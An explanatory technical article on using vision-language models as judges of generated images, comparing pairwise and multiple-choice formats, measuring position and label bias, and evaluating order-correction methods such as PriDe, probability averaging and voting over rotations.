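# Pairwise comparison and multiple-choice selection in vision-language model judging

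## Two ways to ask a model which candidate is best

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text. Most people use one to describe a picture or answer a question about it, but a developer can also show it several pictures and ask which is best. A model used this way is called a judge, and the images, written answers or records of an AI agent's work that it evaluates are called candidates. The practice began with text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes its appeal to the fact that experts judge well but are expensive, while automatic metrics are cheap but, for text, mostly measure overlapping words. A model that reads the candidates might offer some of the experts' judgement at the metrics' price.

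Researchers use image judges to rank image generators, or methods for altering them. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) tests ways to make a generator forget unsafe content, and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking to pick the best of four methods' outputs on 50 cases. Judges also decide which image a user receives. *Maestro* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that rewrites a user's prompt over several rounds, generates a new image each time, and asks a judge whether the new image beats the best one so far. Judges can also guide the training of generators. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes training a vision-language model on people's preferences between images, then using its scores to train an image generator.

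The harm from a bad verdict depends on how the verdict is used. A leaderboard that averages thousands of verdicts can tolerate some random errors. A user who gets the worst of four images has no other verdicts to offset the error, and a generator trained on bad verdicts learns their errors.

### The same four images, asked about in two ways

Suppose a user asks for "a black cat asleep in the basket of a red bicycle" and the generator returns four images. Image C matches the request. In image A, the cat is awake. In image B, the cat is awake and the bicycle is blue. Image D shows a blue bicycle and no cat. People would rank them C, A, B, D, and the judge's task is to find C. Each image keeps its letter wherever it appears in a prompt, and the prompts below use numbers for the positions.

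A pairwise comparison shows two candidates and asks which is better:

> Here are two images made from the prompt "a black cat asleep in the basket of a red bicycle". Which one matches the prompt better? Answer "Image 1" or "Image 2".

The wording adapts a template for comparing text summaries that Gu and colleagues reproduce. Each answer covers only one pair, and four images make six pairs, so the developer has to ask several questions and apply a rule that turns the votes into a winner. Many versions allow ties, and some separate "both good" from "both bad". *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a prompt in which the judge gives a grade from 6 (the first response is significantly better) down to 1 (the second is), plus a confidence between 0 and 1. The prompt includes a warning that most comparisons deserve a confidence of only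 0.2 to 0.5.

A list selection shows all the candidates at once and asks for one choice:

> Here are four images made from the prompt "a black cat asleep in the basket of a red bicycle". Which one matches the prompt best? Answer with a single number from 1 to 4.

A multiple-choice prompt produces a winner from one question, with no votes to count. Gu and colleagues considered this format rarer than the others, but some studies use it. The concept-erasure study arranges its four images at random in a single grid and has the judge output one character. *ArtiMuse* (2025) uses the format for text about images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads several models' written analyses of a picture and must "identify the single best response overall". In *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), the judge receives three or four separately labelled images and picks one. The grid and the separate images are both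 list selection, though a grid presumably leaves less detail for each candidate.

Much of the evidence on judges concerns two other formats. Single-candidate scoring, which papers usually call pointwise scoring, gives each candidate a number without showing the judge the others. In *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark of visual design, for example, the judge sees one image and rates it from 0 to 10 on five dimensions, and a weighted average turns the ratings into a score out of 100. To choose among images A to D this way, a developer would score each one and take the highest. Ties are the obvious problem with this method, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of text-judging models, that judges tend to give several of the four candidates the same rating.

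In full ranking, the judge puts every candidate in order. This can be combined with list selection, as in Seo's main judge, which returns both a choice and a complete ranking that must begin with that choice.

Papers use different names for these methods, which makes results easy to misread. Malik and colleagues use "rankings" for a prompt that shows four answers and asks only for the best. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges on research agents, also has a "ranking judge" that picks a single winner. Its definitions are still useful because they specify what the judge sees. A scoring judge maps one candidate to a number, a pairwise judge maps two candidates to one of them or to a tie, and a list judge maps the whole set to one member of it.

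Pairwise comparison is intuitively appealing because the judge considers two images rather than four, the contrast is direct, and several votes might cancel out an occasional error. Gu and colleagues report that pairwise verdicts match human ones better than scores do. *GenArena* (2026) likewise finds pairwise judging more accurate than single-candidate scoring for image generation, image editing and video. But both results compare pairs with scores. Selecting from a list is also a comparison and doesn't require a numerical score either, so an advantage over scoring doesn't necessarily mean an advantage over list selection.

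### What "reliable" can mean

People who call pairwise votes more reliable may have any of three properties in mind.

- **Agreement.** The judge chooses what people would choose, or what a known answer says is right.
- **Stability under reordering.** The same image wins when the candidates change places. The flip rate measures failures of this kind: it is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes when the order does.
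- **Stability under repetition.** The judge gives the same answer when it gets exactly the same question again.

A model can give different answers to the same question because it usually samples its words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of text judges, consistency across repeated trials was 86% at a temperature of 1.0. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation, but the more consistent answers aren't necessarily better.

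A judge can be consistent and still choose badly, as two imaginary judges of the cat pictures show. One always chooses the first image. It gives the same answer if asked the same question a hundred times, but it picks the correct image, C, only when C comes first. The other always prefers blue bicycles with empty baskets, so it picks D, a wrong answer, in every order and on every repetition.

Real judges can combine high repeat reliability with strong position bias, a tendency to choose a candidate because of where it appears. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the two separately by running 21 models through about 541,000 judgements of text. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest repeat reliability in the study, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but also the worst position bias. Across pairs shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would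 choose the first candidate half the time, and Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from that. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of this pattern, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a judge that was stable but wrong on a task that involved no candidate order. LLaMA-3-8B scored 300 short texts from 0 to 100, three times each, and gave three identical scores on 97.3% of them. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were about 23 points too high. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the mismatch, since their mean correlation with one another was 0.967.

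The best evidence for images comes from Seo, who had Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model, choose among images for 300 prompts about culturally specific scenes, such as a family lunch in Chile. Seo presented each set of images in three orders and compared the choices with human ratings that the judge was not given. The judge chose the same image in all three orders on 121 prompts. It picked a top-rated image on 71% of those prompts, compared with 51% overall, but the remaining 29% of these stable choices were still wrong. Stability under reordering can therefore be decent evidence of a good choice, at least for this judge, but it doesn't replace checking the choice itself.

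### Chance levels and a fair test

Agreement, measured as the share of right answers, can't be compared directly across formats because guessing succeeds at different rates. Random guessing gets half of all pairwise questions right but finds the best of four images only a quarter of the time, so an accuracy of 60% is poor on pairs and respectable on lists of four. Malik and colleagues gave each question in their benchmark one right answer and three wrong ones partly because a baseline of 25% leaves more room between guessing and a good judge.

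A standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a judge has got from chance towards perfection:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When answers are evenly spread, 70% accuracy on pairs gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. On lists of four, 55% accuracy gives the same kappa, (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the right answer on 66.7% of pairs in JudgeBench, a set of text questions with objectively correct answers, for a kappa of only 0.31.

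Ties for the top rating raise the chance level. Seo's sets held three or four images, so a random pick would select any given image 27.8% of the time on average. But people often gave several images in a set the same top rating, so random choice returned a top-rated image 41.9% of the time. The small judge's 51% is only about nine points above that baseline.

Even a perfect chance correction wouldn't make the two accuracies comparable, because they measure different things. Suppose a developer asks a judge about all six pairs of the four images and returns the image with the most wins. If the judge's only mistake is preferring A to C, the best image, then A has three wins to C's two. The user gets the wrong image even though the judge's pairwise accuracy is 83%. Another judge that gets every pair involving C right and every other pair wrong leads to the correct image, although its pairwise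 accuracy is only 50%, which is chance level.

What matters to the user is the output of the whole procedure, with all its questions and its counting rule. A fair test gives both procedures the same sets of candidates, lets each return one, and records how often that one is the best. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls this top-1 accuracy and pairs it with a second measure, recovery:

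recovery = (judge's average quality − random average) / (best possible average − random average)

A recovery of zero means the judge does no better than random choice, and 100% means perfect selection. Top-1 accuracy treats all mistakes alike, whereas recovery counts returning the cat that is awake (image A) as a smaller failure than returning no cat (image D). Landesberg's example has four candidates with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice averages about 0.74, so a judge can gain at most 0.16 on that set, nearly all of it from finding the 0.90 candidate. Applying the formula to Seo's figures gives the small judge a recovery of about 20%, since its choices averaged 0.770, against 0.730 for random choice and 0.929 for the best available.

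The test also has to report how many questions each method asks and how many images it shows the judge. One list question shows four images. Six pairwise questions show twelve, and asking each pair in both orders doubles that to 24. A list procedure could also show 24 images by repeating its question six times in different orders. The 24-image pairwise version should have to outperform that procedure, rather than a single list question.

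In Landesberg's experiments on text answers, whether pairwise comparison beat single-candidate scoring depended on the test. The experiments did not include selection from a list. On 7,000 separate pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though some of the pairs were very easy, which inflated both figures. Landesberg then ran a small pilot with the same model on 40 prompts, each with four candidates, and compared every pair. Scoring recovered 79.8% and pairwise comparison 68.6%, and pairwise comparison used about twice as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. With GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker judge, on 100 prompts, scoring recovered 26.2% and pairwise comparison 12.3%, and pairwise comparison used 2.4 times as many tokens.

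## How a model picks one option from a list, and what option order changes

When a model picks one option from a list, its choice can depend on the order of the options in the prompt, and a single answer is not enough to tell whether it did.

### From several images to one letter

A vision-language model converts each image into a run of tokens and puts them in the same sequence as the text. When a developer supplies the candidates as separate images, the runs follow one another. Most such models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so their representation of each image can reflect earlier images but not later ones.

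A composite puts all the candidates in one picture, so they share its resolution. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) paste two to four candidates, each under a banner with its letter, into a picture of at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side. In one of their tests the judge received 280 tokens for the whole picture, or about 70 for each of four candidates.

The prompt then asks for a letter or a number, and the developer can read the answer in two ways. The first is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and take the highest, which also shows how close the runner-up came. The second is to let the model write its reply and extract the choice from it. Vu and colleagues take the last letter in parentheses, because some of their judges reason at length before answering.

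A model's most probable answer letter can differ from the answer it writes. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four small chat models to reply with a single letter, then compared the most probable letter with the written answer. The two differed on 10% of questions for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-7B. On MMLU, a broad text exam, Gemma scored 30.2% by letter probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers, which also changed less when the options were reordered. For Mistral, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy and sensitivity to order. A developer who relies on letter probabilities should check that the model begins its reply with the letter. Otherwise, some of the apparent order effect may come from the use of letter probabilities.

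### Label bias and position bias

Option B is usually listed second, so a preference for the letter B looks the same as a preference for second place. Choosing an option because of its letter or number is called label bias, as distinct from position bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) separates the two in experiments on 20 text models.

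LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the original MMLU questions, 68.2% when every right answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every right answer was moved to D. GPT-3.5-turbo's score ranged from 60.9% with every right answer at D to 74.2% with every right answer at C.

Zheng and colleagues then separated the effect of the letters from the effect of position. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. This leaves label bias intact but stops any letter from always appearing in the same position. In another they removed the letters and had the model choose the option's wording, which eliminates label bias. For each setup, they computed the model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0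 with no letters, so most of the effect came from the labels.

LLaMA-30B, however, remained clearly biased without the letters, and some Llama 2 models became slightly more biased. Removing the letters also meant the researchers had to read the answers differently (for open models, they compared the likelihood of each option's full wording), so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the letters.

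Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test with one image and four written descriptions. They listed the options as A, B, C, D and then as D, C, B, A. When the wrong descriptions were easy to rule out, three models spread their choices fairly evenly. When the descriptions were very similar, such as those of several blackbird species, LLaVA-1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it should have, wherever A appeared in the list. Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured C in the normal order and D when D came first, which suggests a mixture of both biases. InternVL2.5-8B stayed fairly balanced. A bias that grows as the options become more alike is a problem for judging, because the candidates are often nearly equal.

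When the options are themselves images, position may matter more than the label. Vu and colleagues shifted the candidates in their composites by one place and left the letters where they were. Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model, chose the same position as before on 74% of 538 questions, even though it now held a different candidate. It chose the same candidate as before on only 17%. When the researchers removed the letters from the picture and named the options by position, the model chose the same position 78% of the time. The somewhat larger Gemma-4-E4B did so on 54% of questions, with or without letters. The letters therefore can't explain much of this, though two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule.

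No position seems to be favoured by all models. *DistortBench* (2026), which asks vision-language models to identify distortions in images, found that most were balanced across the four options, but Qwen2-VL 7B strongly favoured C and D. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that models tend to choose first and middle options and avoid the last. A developer therefore has to measure position bias in the specific judge being used, preferably with the same prompt.

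### Image position and list length

A model may also extract less information from an image in some positions than in others. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* by asking one question about 5 to 20 images, such as how many cats each contains, and requesting a separate answer for each image. With ten images, OpenFlamingo, an open model, was right 51.8% of the time about the first image and 59.7% about the last. With 20 images, it scored 36.8% and 50.2%, and random guessing would have scored 34.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on the images at the beginning and end and worst on those in the middle.

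Tian and colleagues attribute part of the problem to causal attention. Accuracy became more even across positions when they let all the images attend to each other, and also when they blocked attention between images. The models they tested are now old, but the test is useful because it doesn't require the model to choose an option, so a preference for a particular letter can't explain the result.

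Option order can matter much more when the options are separate images. Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, gave models a caption and asked for the number of the matching photo. With eight photos, LLaVA-OneVision picked the seventh 49% of the time and never picked the fourth. Its accuracy was 99% when the matching photo came seventh and 0% when it came fourth.

When choosing among four photos, three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were right 52% to 69% of the time. With the same photos in five random orders, they chose the same one every time on only 7% to 20% of questions. The wrong options were random photos, so the task should have been easy. The models also seemed to have the information they needed, because their attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each part of its input, often peaked on the right photo while the model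 chose another. A correction based on these weights raised accuracy to between 95% and 99%.

When the wrong photos looked like the right one, the same correction reached only 66% to 77% accuracy. Attention doesn't reliably show what the model recognised, either. On the look-alike photos, choosing the photo with the most attention gave LLaVA-OneVision 42% accuracy, below the 50% of its ordinary answers. Attention became useful only after Xian and colleagues corrected the attention weights' own position bias.

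Longer lists lower accuracy, partly because guessing succeeds less often. The most detailed evidence comes from text. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models lists of 5 to 160 options, and accuracy fell on every task. As the list grew, the model's score for the right answer dropped sharply, while the scores of the wrong answers held fairly steady. Prompt length wasn't the main reason for the lower accuracy, since adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text had much smaller effects. Early options also gained an advantage, and a right answer placed late was less likely to replace an earlier option as the model's top choice. Splitting 160 options into small groups and choosing in stages raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points on two tasks, as did combining its answers over shuffled orders.

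Some models handle long option lists much better than others. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models remained reliable with 100 options, while HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE 4.0 were nearly perfect on short lists but lost about 70 points in the hardest conditions.

Image judges usually face about four candidates, so the loss on short lists matters more. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) fitted a simple rule to two small text models, using lists of K = 2 to 35 options. If a is accuracy, then

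log(a / (1 − a)) = c − b × log(K − 1)

where c is a constant and b lies between 0.68 and 0.88. Under this rule, a model that gets 90% right with two options gets 77% to 81% right with four, and 45% to 59% with 16. The drop from two options to four looks large, but after correction for chance it is modest: kappa goes from 0.80 to between 0.70 and 0.75.

Adding options barely affects some models. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found no significant difference between 5 and 11 options for GPT-4o and the Llama models on 300 arithmetic problems, although the models generally did better with the shorter lists on a second set of reasoning questions. For images, Xian and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell steadily as the number of photos rose from 2 to 12, but that model's position bias was already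 extreme.

### How often answers change, and where they land

Suppose a judge chooses option A 37% of the time and each of the other three options 21% of the time. It might change its answer on many questions with a mild lean towards A, or on few questions with an overwhelming lean. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows how to tell these two cases apart.

Their method starts by rotating the options. The developer asks each K-option question K times, moving every option along one place each time, so that each option appears once in every position. If the judge chooses the same content every time, it picks each letter once, whether or not the answer is right. Uneven letter totals can therefore come only from questions where the judge's choice changes between rotations.

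Let F be the flip rate, f(r) the share of all answers that fall on letter r, and g(r) the same share among flipped questions only. The overall share is a weighted average of the stable questions and the flipped ones:

f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)

Subtracting the even share, 1/K, from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K)

Every letter's deviation from an even share is F times its deviation among the flipped questions. Standard deviations scale in the same way, so

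SD(f) = F × SD(g)

Ok and colleagues call SD(g) the positional skew. The unevenness of the chosen letters is exactly the flip rate times the positional skew.

For example, suppose a judge flips on 40% of questions, and its answers to those questions are 55% A and 15% each B, C and D. The deviations from 25% are 0.30, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.10, so the skew is √((0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4) = 0.173. The unevenness is 0.40 × 0.173 = 0.069, and A's overall share is 0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 55% = 37%. A second judge that flips on only 16% of questions, but answers A every time on those, has a skew of 0.433. Its unevenness and its overall share of A answers are the same as the first judge's, although the first judge gives order-dependent answers two and a half times as often.

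Ok and colleagues measured both factors on 41 text-model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. This is partly arithmetic, because a question whose answer changes must have at least one wrong answer, so a very accurate model can flip on only a few questions. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was too low for this limit to matter. Flips were most common where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The skew had a much weaker link to accuracy (−0.33) and mostly reflected which letters the model favoured in general.

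Neither factor requires an answer key, so a developer can measure both on ordinary judging questions. However, the identity only describes the recorded answers, not why they changed. Ok and colleagues tested three closed models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. GPT-6 Luna changed 17% of its answers when asked the same question again and 21% when the option order changed. For GPT-6.1 Sol, both figures were below 2%. If a judge samples its answers, its flip rate therefore needs to be compared with a repeat test that keeps the order the same.

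### VisionQ: judging the outputs of computer-vision methods

VisionQ is the most thorough test of these effects when a vision-language model must choose the best of several images. Computer vision papers often show the outputs of competing methods side by side and name the best one on some criterion, such as sharpness or the preservation of thin structures. Vu and colleagues turned such comparisons from 109 papers into 309 questions, each with two to four cropped images. They hid the captions and shuffled the images. The correct answer is the image that the source paper named as best.

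This key may be biased, because the claimed winner is always the authors' own method or a variant of it. To check it, two people familiar with computer vision judged 126 of the questions without knowing which method produced which image. On the 88 questions where both made a choice, one picked the authors' winner 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%, compared with about 33% by chance. They agreed with each other on 70.5% of those questions. The key is therefore reasonable but far from certain.

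Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of 21 judges, with 68.6% agreement against a chance level of 32.2%. Grok-4.20 was the weakest at 39.8%, below the 41.7% from an automatic image-quality score that ignores the question. On the 47 questions where both people and the authors agreed, Gemini reached 80.9%.

Vu and colleagues then changed one part of the input at a time for six judges. The table shows the results as percentages. These results come from a new run, so the ordinary scores differ slightly from those above.

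| Judge | Ordinary score | Same image in every order | Plurality vote over orders | Criterion removed | Blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6 | 20.4 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 53.7 | 41.1 | 47.6 | 52.1 | 30.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 51.5 | 60.2 | 51.8 | 26.9 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2 | 51.1 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 30.4 |
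| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 31.1 |

The order test used every rotation of the image list. The share of questions on which a judge chose the same image in every rotation ranged from 20.4% for the smallest model to 64.7% for Gemini, compared with 13.8% for random guessing. Every judge's average accuracy over the rotations stayed within four points of its ordinary score, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would miss nearly all of this instability.

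MiMo, GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini chose the last option in 36% to 39% of their answers, compared with 30% for an even spread. The three Gemma models had no overall preference for the last option.

To test whether the judges applied the named criterion, Vu and colleagues replaced each question with "Which output is better overall?" The judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy, so a high score on questions about sharpness is weak evidence that a judge can assess sharpness in particular. The judges may still have applied the criterion when it was named, because the best image overall is often also the sharpest or most complete. A stronger test would use pairs of criteria that favour different images, but VisionQ has none.

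Replacing the images with blank tiles or with images from a different question reduced all six judges to roughly chance accuracy, so the judges depended on the pictures. Mirroring every image barely changed the accuracy of the three judges tested, so they were probably not recalling the published figures.

In another control, the researchers restored missing parts of the question and added the input or target image from the original figure where one existed. This raised the five larger judges' scores by 5 to 10 points but lowered the smallest judge's by 9. Even with that image, all six judges did worse on faithfulness to a reference image than on the form of objects (56% against 72% for GPT-5.3-codex), so the lack of the image can't fully explain their weakness on faithfulness.

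### Correcting for order

Telling the model to ignore option order is the easiest remedy, but it works badly. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, but its accuracy then varied slightly more with the letter of the right answer than it had before. A similar instruction cut LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 67.5% to 50.5% in the four-photo test by Xian and colleagues.

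Other remedies work on the answers, as the cat pictures can illustrate. Suppose that, judging by content alone, the model would give the matching image C a probability of 40%, A 30%, B 20% and D 10%. Suppose also that it gives whichever image comes first seven times the weight it would otherwise have. In the order A, B, C, D, the probabilities become 75% for A, 7% for B, 14% for C and 4% for D, so the model picks A. It picks the first image in every rotation of this order, so each image wins once.

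**Dividing out a letter prior.** Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, assumes that each letter's probability is proportional to a fixed weight for the letter, called the prior, times a weight for the option's content. The developer asks a small sample of the questions, perhaps 5%, in every rotation and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. Each option appears once under each letter, so content contributes equally to every letter's average, and any remaining differences come from the prior. The developer asks every other question once and divides each letter's probability by its estimated prior. In the cat example, dividing the first position's probability by seven leaves C ahead in every order. The estimate combines label and position bias because each letter keeps its usual place.

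**Averaging probabilities over rotations.** The developer asks every question in every rotation and averages the log-probabilities given to each image. Each image comes first exactly once, so the sevenfold advantage cancels and C wins. This method doesn't assume that the same preference applies to every question, but it multiplies the number of questions.

**Voting over rotations.** The developer records only the winner in each order and returns the image with the most wins. In the cat example, this gives a four-way tie. Counting only wins discards the model's partial preference for C, which was present in the probabilities.

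A plurality vote lowered accuracy for five of the six VisionQ judges, though the drop was statistically clear only for the two smallest judges. One cause is the scoring rule, which counts every tie as wrong. A judge that guesses at random gets 50% of two-option questions right when asked once. With a vote over both orders, it must guess the right image twice, so it scores 25%. Chance accuracy falls from 33% to 26% with three options and from 25% to 19% with four. On VisionQ's mix of questions, random guessing would score about 32% without voting and 22% with it.

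Real judges aren't guessing, but an unstable judge loses points for a similar reason. Its votes scatter, so the right image often ties with or loses to an image that happened to win twice. If the developer broke ties at random, some of the loss would disappear. Only Gemma-4-31B gained, going from 56.0% to 60.2%. Most of that gain came from its unusually poor score in the original order, since its average over the rotations was already 59.7%.

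Probability averaging did much better on VisionQ-MCQ, a larger question set that Vu and colleagues built from the same collection of papers. Its prompts also include the figure's caption. On 538 test questions, averaging raised Gemma-4-E4B's score from 47.0% to 56.7%, using an average of 2.8 calls per question. Voting did badly again, lowering the same model's score to 31.4%, so the advantage of averaging can't come only from the different question set. Voting counts a narrow loss in one rotation and a clear win in another equally, while averaging gives the clear win more weight.

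PriDe added only 0.9 points on these questions because the model's estimated letter preferences were close to even. The model's answer stayed in the same place on 54% of questions when the images moved, but the favoured place probably varied from question to question, so the preferences mostly cancelled out in the overall average. Xian and colleagues found a related problem in their photo test, where the bias changed with the position of the correct image. Even so, PriDe raised accuracy there from 51.7% to 63.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 69.0% to 76.3% for InternVL3-8B, though it added only half a point for LLaVA-OneVision.

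Ok and colleagues' two factors explain why remedies that look equally good can differ in what they fix. On text questions with at least three options, Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. Without correction, accuracy varied by 16.7 points depending on which letter held the right answer. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points and multiplication to 8.2. PriDe mainly reduced the skew and left the flip rate almost unchanged, while multiplication removed about a third of the flips. Using both methods reduced the variation to 5.3 points.

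Fewer flips didn't always mean better answers. Multiplication raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that got the same wrong answer in every order also rose, by 6.2 points. Voting returns the same answer whichever rotation comes first, so its flip rate is always zero, even when that answer is wrong.

Vu and colleagues also trained Gemma-4-E4B to choose the authors' winner. They showed it pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, that differed only in the chosen letter, and repeated each question in every rotation of the options. The resulting model, VisionQ-Judge, scored 61.0% on questions from papers outside the training set, up from 50.4% before training. A version trained without reordered copies scored 52.4%, and one trained with a single reordered copy of each question scored 57.7%. These two versions also had fewer training pairs, so order may not explain the whole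 difference.

A trained judge needs only one call per question. In the runs comparing it with the other remedies, VisionQ-Judge scored 57.4% with a single call, about the same as the untrained model with averaging, and 61.2% when combined with averaging. These runs used a different type of GPU, which by itself changed the untrained model's answer on more than a fifth of the questions. When the images shifted by one place, VisionQ-Judge followed its earlier choice 58% of the time, up from 37% before training. It still kept its accuracy when the criterion was missing.

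## How a model compares two candidates, and what swapping them corrects

A pairwise question has only two possible orders, so a developer can easily try both. Doing so exposes position bias and corrects part of it. The size of the correction depends on what the developer does when the two answers disagree.

### One vote

The rankings in *GenArena* come from a typical prompt for judging image edits. The judge receives the user's instruction, the original image and two edited versions, labelled Response A and Response B. It compares them in writing on four criteria: how well each follows the instruction, how well it preserves the rest of the original, its visual quality, and the legibility of any text in it. The judge then gives a grade from 1 to 6, names the better response and states its confidence, but only the named response counts as the vote.

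The scale has no midpoint, so an unsure judge must give a 4, which leans towards A, or a 3, which leans towards B. Some prompts allow a tie, and *GenArena* tests the effect of this on pairs from GenAI-Bench, a collection of human preferences. Where people had a clear favourite, a judge that was allowed to call ties did so on 38% to 39% of the pairs. It was right on 54.9% of all these pairs, against 83.9% when it had to choose.

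The judge often had useful information about the pairs it called ties. When it was allowed to call ties but picked a winner, it was right about 89% of the time. If forcing a choice left those verdicts unchanged, the judge must have been right on about 75% of the pairs it would otherwise have called ties. But with a single forced vote, the judge has to pick a winner even when there isn't one, so it misses every pair that people considered equal. With a tie option, it recognised 65% of those pairs.

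The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the responses. *GenArena* doesn't rely on this instruction and uses an order swap, in which the judge sees every pair a second time with the edits exchanged. The labels stay in place, so the edit that was Response A becomes Response B. A swap therefore measures only the combined effect of position bias and label bias.

### How often a swap changes the verdict

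*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) compares the effect of swapping two image edits with the effect of repeating the question unchanged. Five judges compared 616 pairs of edits and could declare a tie. Both edits in each pair were made from the same image and instruction. Repeating the question reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and swapping the edits reversed far more. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 10.5% of its verdicts on repetition and 60.9% after the swap.

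Their stability measure also counts a change between a win and a tie. On that measure, the swap changed 10% of verdicts for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 15% for GPT-5.5, 20% for Kimi K2.5, 31% for GPT-4o with an older set of instructions called VIEScore, and 65% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Gemini was the most stable of the five under the swap, but its scores for single images moved the most when Huang and colleagues made changes that shouldn't have mattered.

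Training a model to compare pairs can reduce flips but doesn't eliminate them. Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, trained two models to judge the aesthetics of videos. On AesVideo-Bench, a set of pairs labelled by experts, the model that answers directly flipped on 16.4% of pairs and the one that writes out its reasoning first flipped on 21.1%, compared with 29.9% for UniRM, an existing general-purpose judge. The two models had this advantage only on AesVideo-Bench, which came from the same collection as their training data; on videos from GenAI-Bench, all three models flipped on 10.4% to 10.8% of pairs. The reasoning model was slightly more accurate than the direct one on AesVideo-Bench (69.4% against 68.9%), despite flipping more.

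Other papers report accuracy in each order instead of a flip rate. *EditReward* (2025) describes a test of Gemini 2.0 Flash on GenAI-Bench in which the model was right 55.3% of the time when the better image was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right. This gap of about five points measures only the net preference for one side, so it can be much smaller than the flip rate. For example, a judge that picks the left image in both orders on 30% of pairs and the right image in both orders on 25% has an accuracy gap of five points but a flip rate of 55%.

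The gap does set a minimum for the flip rate, because a judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other must have changed its choice. The flip rate also can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because with a forced choice every flip produces exactly one wrong answer. The last column of the table applies both limits to figures from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which gives the accuracy of three judges on HPDv3, a large set of human preferences between generated images.

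| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed order | Gap in points | Possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 | 35–66% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 | 33–55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 | 30–47% |

Gaps this large also imply that the benchmark's original order puts the preferred image mostly on one side. If the preferred image came first in half of the pairs, a bias towards the first image would help as often as it hurt in either order, and the gap would be close to zero. A developer who ran only the original order would measure 91.7% accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its average over both orders is 76.6%.

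*Auto-Rubric as Reward* proposes giving the judge written criteria that a model has generated from examples of preferences. The criteria reduced the gaps by only 2 to 4 points. Adding examples of human preferences, with the reasons for them, reduced the gaps to about 9 to 10 points and raised average accuracy to between 85% and 91%. Better guidance can evidently remove much of the bias, but even the best of these judges had a gap of 8.9 points.

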